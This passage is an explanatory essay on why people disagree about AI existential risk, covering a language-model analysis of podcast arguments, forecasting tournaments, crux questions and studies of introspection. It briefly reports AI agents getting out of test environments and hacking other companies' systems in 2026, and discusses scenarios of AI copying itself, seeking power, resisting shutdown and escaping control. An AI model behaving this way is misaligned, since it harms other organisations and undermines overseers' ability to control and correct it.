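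Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments about existential risk under five questions. More than half of the arguments concern either whether people can engineer an AI system's motives and keep it under control or how quickly decisive capability could emerge. The other three questions are whether the danger comes from human misuse or from AI itself, whether AI would protect humanity or succeed it, and whether precautions are premature or overdue.

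In the first version, the team saw a single theme behind such questions: whether AI is designed by people or emerges and surprises them. The theme fits LeCun and Yampolskiy well, but it is the team's own interpretation of the results and is broad enough to fit almost any argument about control.

Disagreements about jobs most often came from different forecasts. Eight guests argued that new kinds of work have always replaced the work that machines took over, and will again. Others thought AI would break this pattern, or would destroy jobs faster than schools and governments could respond. Better employment data will help settle this, though perhaps not before the people affected need an answer.

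Values and definitions seem to matter more in the arguments about relationships, where guests disagreed, for example, about whether a bond with a machine can be genuine. Evaluative premises were the root of the disagreement in 29.6 per cent of cases, 4 percentage points more than expected. But the 255 pairs come from only 34 optimistic conclusions and 25 pessimistic ones, so one unusual argument can affect dozens of pairs.

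To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues drew 2,000 new samples of the conclusions, letting the same conclusion appear more than once, and recalculated the results each time. The 95 per cent interval for the 4-point difference ran from 9 points below the expected share to 17 above it. For definitions, it ran from 1 below to 17 above. Both differences could easily be due to chance. A simpler test that treated all the pairs as independent would have put the probability of getting the definitions result by chance at less than one in 10,000.

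The main results on existential risk still hold under the stricter method. Causal premises were the root 11.5 points more often than expected (interval 6 to 17), and forecasts were the root 15 points more often (interval 11 to 19). Even this method may overstate how certain the results are, because it treats two conclusions by the same guest as independent.

Some disagreements were about values, but these often depended on other disagreements. They made up 16.1 per cent of all conflicts and 11.1 per cent of the root conflicts. A few guests differed from the rest on whether human extinction would be a disaster. One argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction from a disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting.

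An "evaluative" conflict can be about standards of evidence rather than morals. Koçak and colleagues used the label for a conflict between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom over whether anyone can validly give a probability of catastrophe from AI.

### Podcast guests are not a sample of experts

Fridman chose the guests, who include writers, film-makers and entrepreneurs as well as AI researchers. About 88 per cent of those who discussed AI risk were men. The podcast offers very little evidence about policymakers, who made up a smaller share of the guests who discussed AI risk than of all guests. In the first version, the models could not extract any argument about AI risk from the interview with Donald Trump. In that version, guests from policy, government and the armed forces were also more pessimistic than academics, but in the revision the difference could have been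 due to chance.

The guests weren't replying to each other either. The models compared Jim Keller, a chip designer, with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, although their interviews were more than 400 episodes apart. The recordings go back to 2018, and the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47 per cent higher after the release of ChatGPT. Some apparent disagreement may therefore come from comparing an old forecast with a new one, and the earlier speaker may since have changed their mind.

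Public speech also differs from private reasoning. LeCun worked for a company that gave away its models, and in the same interview he explained how this helped its business. He may have fully believed his case for AI's safety, but he also had a professional reason to make it. Koçak and colleagues assume only that guests were trying to be coherent and don't treat the extracted arguments as complete mental models.

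Sorting people into optimists and pessimists can also separate people who hold nearly the same view. Four guests argued that AI's real dangers are present ones, such as bias, fraud and inequality, and that a catastrophe from superintelligence is speculative. The models classified these arguments as optimistic about existential risk. Another guest argued that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts people from the harm AI already does, and the models classified that as pessimistic. Many AI ethics researchers hold views like these, so comparing the two camps is a poor way to find out where ethics researchers disagree with others.

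Other labels look like plain mistakes. In the arguments about relationships, the models labeled the worry that deceptive AI could damage social trust as an optimistic argument.

### What did people check?

Two people independently reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments. Neither found invented content, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models could turn a summary into a list of premises. But the arguments came from 30 model-written summaries, so the reviewers couldn't have noticed if a summary had left out something important, such as LeCun's remark about language models.

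Koçak and colleagues didn't check the later steps, on which the percentages depend. No human reviewed a sample of pairs to see whether the guests really disagreed, whether the models had assigned the disagreement the right type, or whether it was the root. The team did inspect 31 conflicts whose labels fell outside the five types or combined two of them. They relabelled 11 and excluded 20, which made almost no difference to the results. But these were only 0.14 per cent of all the conflicts and were chosen for their odd labels, so they can't show how often an ordinary label was wrong.

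For the rest, the evidence of reliability is that the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, the DeepSeek and Anthropic models both found 74 per cent of the conflicts, and in 60 per cent of cases they also agreed on exactly where the conflict lay. When they found the same conflict, they assigned it the same type 85 per cent of the time. For 73 per cent of the conflicts, both models agreed with the final decision on whether the conflict was a root. These rates are respectable, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

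In an earlier study by members of the same team, language models identified the source of conflicts from short descriptions nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many to causal beliefs. The same bias could produce the main finding on existential risk, that causal beliefs are the most common root of disagreement. If a fifth of the causal roots really belonged to other types, the causal share would fall from 40 to 32 per cent, still a little above the expected 29. If three in ten did, it would fall to 28 per cent, and causal beliefs would no longer be more common than expected.

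The types are also hard to tell apart. LeCun claimed that intelligence doesn't inherently lead to a desire for domination. The models labelled this claim factual, though it is about what intelligence causes. Relabelling such claims as causal would increase the causal share and reduce the factual one, which would strengthen the main finding. Nobody knows whether this error is more common than the reverse.

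Comparing the two versions shows roughly how much the results depend on the procedure, since most of the episodes are the same. On existential risk, the shares of causal, forecast and factual roots each changed by less than 4 percentage points, but the share of definitions fell from 17.3 to 4.0 per cent and that of values rose from 1.2 to 11.1 per cent. On jobs, the causal share fell from 59.0 to 37.8 per cent and forecasts became the most common root, though the first version had only 39 pairs on that topic. The figures for values and definitions are therefore much less reliable than the finding that opponents disagree more about causes and forecasts than about facts. That finding is fairly stable, and a structured debate between forecasters reached a similar conclusion.

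A few days of human work would improve on this. Several people could classify the same few hundred pairs from the transcripts instead of the summaries, without seeing the models' answers. The team could also send guests their own arguments to correct, as the Irish researchers did with their participants' maps, and ask which premise, if false, would change their conclusion.

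## What happened when opponents searched for cruxes together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk, had them argue for weeks or months, and then checked whether they had changed their minds. Unlike the podcast guests, these participants had to answer one another. Few changed their minds by much, and the second time the institute tried to find out why.

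### From a tournament to a smaller project

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. A total of 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had an incentive to share their most persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

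Critics had several explanations. Some suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that participants talked less as the months went by.

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to test such explanations. They published their report in 2024 and a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what would settle their disagreement. Usually, scientists with clashing models design a study to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). No study could test a prediction about 2100, so these participants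 looked for questions that would have answers by 2030.

The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. For the "concerned" group, it recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI and whom it expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Its search for this group began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

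The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when people became combative. Most of the sceptics also questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median member of the concerned group.

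| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. On a log scale it shrank by only about 7 per cent, as the ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167.

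Even this probably overstates the effect of the arguments. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to react. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. The project had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so we can't tell how much the estimates would have changed without it.

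### Did the two sides misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments.

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups said the sceptics' case rested on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of evidence behind theoretical arguments. They also broadly agreed that the main arguments for concern were that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably share human goals, and that companies have incentives to be careless.

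However, the sceptics' version of the concerned case omitted the first claim on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. Soares made the same point against Carlsmith's six premises. The sceptics may have been able to repeat most of the other side's claims and still have missed the one that connected them.

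The team also judged how well the lists matched itself. A stricter test would have shuffled the summaries and asked participants which ones their own side had written. Still, after a median of 80 hours, the sceptics are unlikely to have stayed sceptical mainly because nobody had explained the argument to them.

### Would events before 2030 settle the argument?

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants and the team proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. The table shows the median answers to six of these questions.

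| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
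| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

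Each figure is a separate median, so a row can combine answers from several people and needn't add up as one person's would.

The first question was the best convergent crux, meaning the one most likely to bring the two sides closer. It concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some version of this question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one member of the concerned group.

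Even so, it would settle very little of the disagreement. In the typical pair, a sceptic under the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent if evaluators found these abilities and down to 19.4 per cent if they didn't, while Blake would barely move either way. The gap would grow to about 30 points after a positive finding or shrink to about 19 after a negative one. Using the compromise probability of 22 per cent for a positive finding, the average gap would be 21.7 points. By the institute's measure, this closes about 5 per cent of their disagreement.

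The expected improvement comes mostly from the case where evaluators haven't found these abilities by 2030, which will make the concerned group slightly less worried. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1 per cent chance.

Members of the concerned group also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed, while others thought it would be reassuring because it would show that evaluators could catch such a system in time. One sceptic, James, doubted that it would matter much, since a model might barely have the abilities and the discovery would prompt people to work harder on safety. The team could easily have missed these differences in causal belief if it had collected only the numbers.

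The last row of the table matters for policymakers. The two sides held very different views on whether the US government would require testing, but the median person on each side wouldn't change their estimate of the risk if it did. They may still have thought testing useful, because most participants seem to have considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. A testing law might reduce the risk, but a government might pass one only because AI had become alarming, and these two considerations could cancel out. To find out whether participants thought the law would help, the team would have had to ask about its effect with everything else held fixed.

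Some other popular topics also had no value for the median person on either side. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 per cent a year and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. In some cases this was because of the wording. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, but four published demonstrations of this wouldn't have changed their views. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce.

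### How reliable were the answers?

Few people have practice at conditional forecasts, and some of these were shaky. One question was about two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of existential risk if both disasters happened was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour, it was 17 per cent, lower than the estimate they had started with. In the longer version, one person answered 90 per cent and another answered 6.

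A crux found by this method is a person's prediction about what would change their mind, and people may be bad at making such predictions. Members of the concerned group often said that new policies would make little difference to their estimates. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the attention policymakers were paying to AI.

Each side had at most 11 people, so chance could also easily have changed the order of many questions. The evaluation question stayed near the top when the team accounted for this, but most of the lower rankings mean little.

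### Each side trusts its own experts

The most informative question for each group, among those with answers by 2030, was whether people like them would change their minds. For sceptics it was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. (Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

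Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimate at all if those researchers halved theirs. One of them, Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Because most of these sceptics wouldn't change their estimate, the question was the strongest divergent crux, and would be expected to increase the disagreement in the typical pair by about 10 per cent.

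Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that if people whose judgment they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened, and weren't simply planning to follow their friends. That is sensible, but it makes these questions nearly useless for finding causal beliefs, because someone who would change their mind if the superforecasters did hasn't said what would change the superforecasters' minds.

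The two groups had no other top questions in common. The concerned group wanted to know whether anyone would find a convincing theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Such a solution would cut that group's median estimate to 2 per cent but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. Sceptics cared more about whether technology capable of killing everyone would exist, whether an AI would influence an election by itself, and whether a company would have to shut down a system that sought power. Research on one side's main uncertainty would therefore often do little to persuade the other.

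### Agreement over a thousand years

The evidence is stronger for the third explanation, that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 (the sceptics' median probability was 90 per cent and the concerned group's was 88 per cent), but they disagreed about what would follow.

The team asked about bad outcomes including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how highly people rate their own lives.

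| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups are fairly close on the last row. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would do terrible harm at some point in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. But the median member of the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

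This agreement is weaker than it looks. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and the set of outcomes was so broad that people could reach similar totals while imagining different disasters. The agreement would also help an official very little, because governments need to act now if the danger will arrive in 2045 but can spend generations studying it if it will arrive in 2450.

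The largest disagreement was about extinction before 2100, and its size depended on the cause. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally kill everyone was 12 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.02 per cent, a 600-fold difference. The medians for people using AI to cause extinction were 0.5 and 0.03 per cent, about a 17-fold difference. The sceptics disagreed much more with Tom, who fears loss of control, than with Ruth, who fears misuse.

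Many sceptics doubted that an AI system would have a motive to kill everyone, since most possible goals don't require it. Others expected robotics to progress slowly, or companies to be slow to adopt new systems. The concerned group replied that a system could act through computers or pay people to act for it, and that almost any ambitious goal would give it a reason to take resources that humans need.

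Rapid economic growth was the clearest case of an event that participants interpreted in opposite ways. They considered a year before 2070 in which world output rose more than 15 per cent above its previous peak. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 43 per cent, and the sceptics 2 per cent. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an AI system able to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if they were earning so much from it. A debate only about how fast AI will make the economy grow would not reveal this disagreement.

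Some sceptics were also concerned despite their low estimates. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response. The two groups might therefore have agreed on more policies than their forecasts suggest, but the project didn't ask them to choose any.

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, including different ideas of what counts as good evidence. The team inferred this from how participants argued and didn't test it directly.

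### Better questions from interviews

Perhaps the best question closes only 5 per cent of the gap because nobody has yet thought of a good one. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues looked for better questions by turning their interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged how much they would learn from each one.

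The team then compared 13 of these questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among questions with answers between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

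A question nine times as informative as a popular one may still not be very informative. The best interview question, about AI killing large numbers of people and society responding badly, would on average give the superforecasters 6.3 per cent of what they would learn from knowing whether AI will cause extinction. The best platform question would give them 0.28 per cent. It was also easy for the interview questions to do better, because the platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction.

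The second-best interview question was about a country where AI systems take away people's access to ordinary institutions, such as by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year or stopping at least 5 per cent of adults from taking part in a national election. AI ethics researchers worry about a smaller version of this, in which people can't appeal against a computer's decision. The superforecasters in this study would treat the large version as a warning about extinction, so the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety may be closer than the hostility between the two fields suggests.

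All eight judges were relatively sceptical about AI risk, so the scores show which questions would inform sceptics like them. In the smaller set of answers from experts, questions about alignment mattered more, as they did for Rosenberg's concerned group. But every expert was highly concerned and every superforecaster was fairly sceptical, so the study can't show whether the two groups valued different questions because of their training or their existing views.

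The method also takes a lot of work. It took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future teams write only one or two questions per interview, or use language models for some of it.

### Who has been right so far?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

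| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results all depend on progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be. Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen, for example, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

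Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. A reader of the 2023 results had argued that if the case for AI risk couldn't persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, it was probably weak. The later scoring weakens this argument, since the superforecasters had no advantage over the experts and did worse on AI. But it doesn't show that the worried side is right, because someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI will pass exams may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

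On the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, superforecasters' estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040 moved closer to the experts'. The panel rated that impact on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

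The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI here meant a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10 per cent at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

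These forecasts may still be too slow. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put one of Anthropic's models at 3.1 hours.

This does not show that the sceptics are coming round to the concerned view. Even in 2023 they expected very capable AI this century, and they gave low estimates of the risk because of what they thought would happen afterwards. The two groups could agree about the date of AGI and still disagree about what would follow it.

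### What has become of the 2023 cruxes?

Most of the questions from 2023 don't close until 2030, but at least one of the events they cover has already happened. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which were on the 2023 list of famous mathematical problems.

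The median sceptic had given such an event a 20 per cent chance and the median member of the concerned group 10 per cent. Yet by their own answers it should barely change their views. The sceptics' median would be 0.12 per cent instead of 0.1, and the concerned group's would be 20 instead of 23.8. Presumably they thought that exceptional mathematical ability would reveal little about an AI system's goals or whether people can control it. They may have misjudged how they would react, but if they were right, one of AI's most impressive achievements is almost irrelevant to their disagreement.

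Another weak crux was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. The answer would reduce the typical pair's disagreement by less than 1 per cent. In May 2026, AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was approaching the accuracy of the users' combined forecast but was still far from that of the site's professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

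The question about dangerous abilities is harder to judge. It requires METR, or a project with similar aims, to conclude that the best models can devise effective plans to copy themselves, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The models must do this in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems, but those incidents alone don't meet the requirement. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may have shown that it can acquire resources, but it hasn't necessarily made a workable plan to copy itself or resisted attempts to turn it off. A company's report of an incident also isn't an evaluator's conclusion about all three abilities.

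The wording leaves room for argument even if evaluators reach such a conclusion. A model that starts a new copy whenever someone deletes the old one has avoided deactivation in a sense, but this is far easier than hiding in a secure data centre while its makers search for it. The evaluators would decide for themselves what counts as "effective". A concerned participant and a sceptic could both accept the finding and still disagree about whether it was the event they had in mind in 2023.

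The 2026 incidents come closer to another of the sceptics' top questions, which was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive systems after the system sought power. Hacking without instructions counted as seeking power. At least one company temporarily stopped training its most capable models in 2026 after one of them gained access to the internet. Whether the incidents count depends on whether a pause is an attempt to disable a system, and whether an agent that hacks during a test is acting on its own. If the answer to the question were yes, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential risk only to 0.2 per cent.

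### Other attempts to bring opponents together

The institute later worked with METR on a narrower subject. In their pilot survey (METR, 2025), eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI might speed up its own development and how this would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. METR wanted the survey because people disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply, even as those measurements improve. Better tests alone won't settle that disagreement, so it makes sense to ask people what they would conclude from a result before anyone knows it.

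Psychologists have an easier task because they can often run an experiment that settles their dispute. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes how AI helped in a collaboration between psychologists who disagreed about whether people from minorities stand out more in others' perception. AI might help opponents in the AI debate too, for example by pointing out that they are using "shutdown" in different senses, but it can't give them an experiment that shows what will happen by 2100.

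Public events reach far more people than eight weeks of moderated calls, but they attract an unusual audience. People who came to the Harvard event on existential risk were already much more worried than AI researchers in general, so if they changed their minds, that would be weak evidence of how sceptics respond to the same arguments.

In November 2025, two groups of prominent opponents instead published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon slips out of human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. The two groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until what they called "strong AGI" exists, and that it would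 stop being one if strong AGI arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that governments need to know more about what AI companies are doing.

The two sides still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to arrive. But they agreed more about what its arrival would mean than most of Rosenberg's participants did about what their own cruxes would mean. In this they resemble the hypothetical Alice and Bob, who disagreed mainly about whether an economic boom would happen. Neither side needed to settle the disagreement about timing before recommending that companies disclose more.

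## Do the maps capture people's real reasons, and do they miss values?

Interviews, surveys and structured debates all depend on what people say about their own thinking. But someone can sincerely explain a judgment and still be wrong about what caused it. If Tom is wrong about why he fears losing control of AI, a researcher could map his stated beliefs accurately and still not learn what would change his mind.

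### Reasons found afterwards

In the 1970s, psychologists ran a fake consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked whether position had influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

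Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this and many other experiments to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people name whatever cause seems likely, much as an onlooker would. In another experiment, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, and some copies left out a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out did not change how moving students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it added to the effect, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same.

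People can even mistake an effect for its cause. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, and so found his accent and appearance more irritating. But they said his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. An official who distrusts AI companies might make the same mistake, judging their systems dangerous because of that distrust and then citing the danger as the reason for the distrust.

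Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are often right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore show that such errors happen, but not how often experts make them when explaining views they have defended for years.

Motives can distort reasoning too. *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, argues that people who want to reach a conclusion tend to search their memories and weigh evidence in ways that favor it. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people perceive risk, writes that motives can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that this sometimes happens to expert scientists.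 A researcher at a company that sells AI and one at a charity that exists to prevent an AI disaster would both have something to lose by changing their minds.

The same doubt applies to a 2023 survey about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the reasons 342 Americans gave for disagreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thirty-six per cent said that other problems mattered more, 23 per cent that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 9 per cent that people would keep it under control. Rethink Priorities warns that these reasons may be rationalisations. People may also have several reasons to disagree, so answering the one they gave wouldn't change their view. For example, one respondent didn't see why people couldn't just shut off a dangerous computer, but might still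 object to the statement after hearing a good answer.

Recent evidence gives more support to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. The team used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match.

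Participants also described their choices better than observers who had seen every choice and were paid to be accurate, so they probably weren't just inferring their answers from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had looked only at the most important one. Morris and colleagues think that earlier studies underrated people by assuming that everyone weighs up every attribute, since only 40 per cent of the participants in their own study did so.

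A forecast about AI is harder to explain than a choice of home. The participants saw a list of attributes and reported on them straight after choosing, whereas Tom formed his view over years of reading, work and friendships. But a researcher could adapt the method by showing him 100 pairs of imaginary futures and asking which in each pair is more dangerous. The futures would differ in how fast AI improves, how many companies lead and whether tests can detect deception. She could then compare the factors that drove his answers with the crux he names.

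The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she decided by comparing the knit of the stockings, without knowing that their position influenced the comparison. Similarly, Tom may be wrong about why he came to believe that AI systems will resist shutdown, but right that he believes it.

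A causal map is still useful in that case. Anyone can test the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown, whatever led Tom to make it. His stated reasons also constrain him in public, because if one fails he has to find another, as supporters of the Idaho bill did when they switched from arguing about bias to arguing about secrecy. The map is least reliable for predicting what will change his mind. To find that out, a researcher has to show people like Tom the evidence and compare them with a similar group who haven't seen it.

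### When the question shapes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its panel, and asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. In November 2025, it reported that the average expert on the panel gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance, although it had not asked for that probability.

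Two experts can predict the same share of the vote for a scenario while disagreeing about how probable it is. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't. She should predict a share of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. The other gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance but trusts the panel less, and expects those shares to be 80 and 20 per cent. He should predict 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, which is also 26 per cent.

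After critics pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The correction didn't fix the data, because nobody knows how many people misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The institute asked about a vote because experts may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote would give it a result to score the forecasts against. It could have asked for each expert's own probability as well as the predicted vote and still had that result. The later AGI question from the Forecasting Research Institute was clearer because it asked for the probability that most of the panel would agree.

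Critics also objected to the scenarios. Experts couldn't answer "none of these", and even in the slow scenario, robots could load dishwashers in some homes and AI could write songs as good as a major record label's. Calling this "slow" might have led people to treat it as the least they should expect. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" allows for slower progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

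The format of a question can have a much larger effect than this. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent among people asked for a percentage. Among people asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who have no settled estimate seem to form one based on how the question is presented.

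O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that surveys asking researchers for probabilities hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and that the people closest to a technology tend to be the least certain about it. Their own survey offers little direct evidence of this. When asked whether companies should be free to train AI on public text and images, 5 per cent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 per cent of the British public. They also concede that people will interpret even a careful question in different ways. Open questions avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell whether someone who worries about extinction thinks its chance is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

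Numerical estimates can still show uncertainty. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, Lohn (2026) asks how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star if you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

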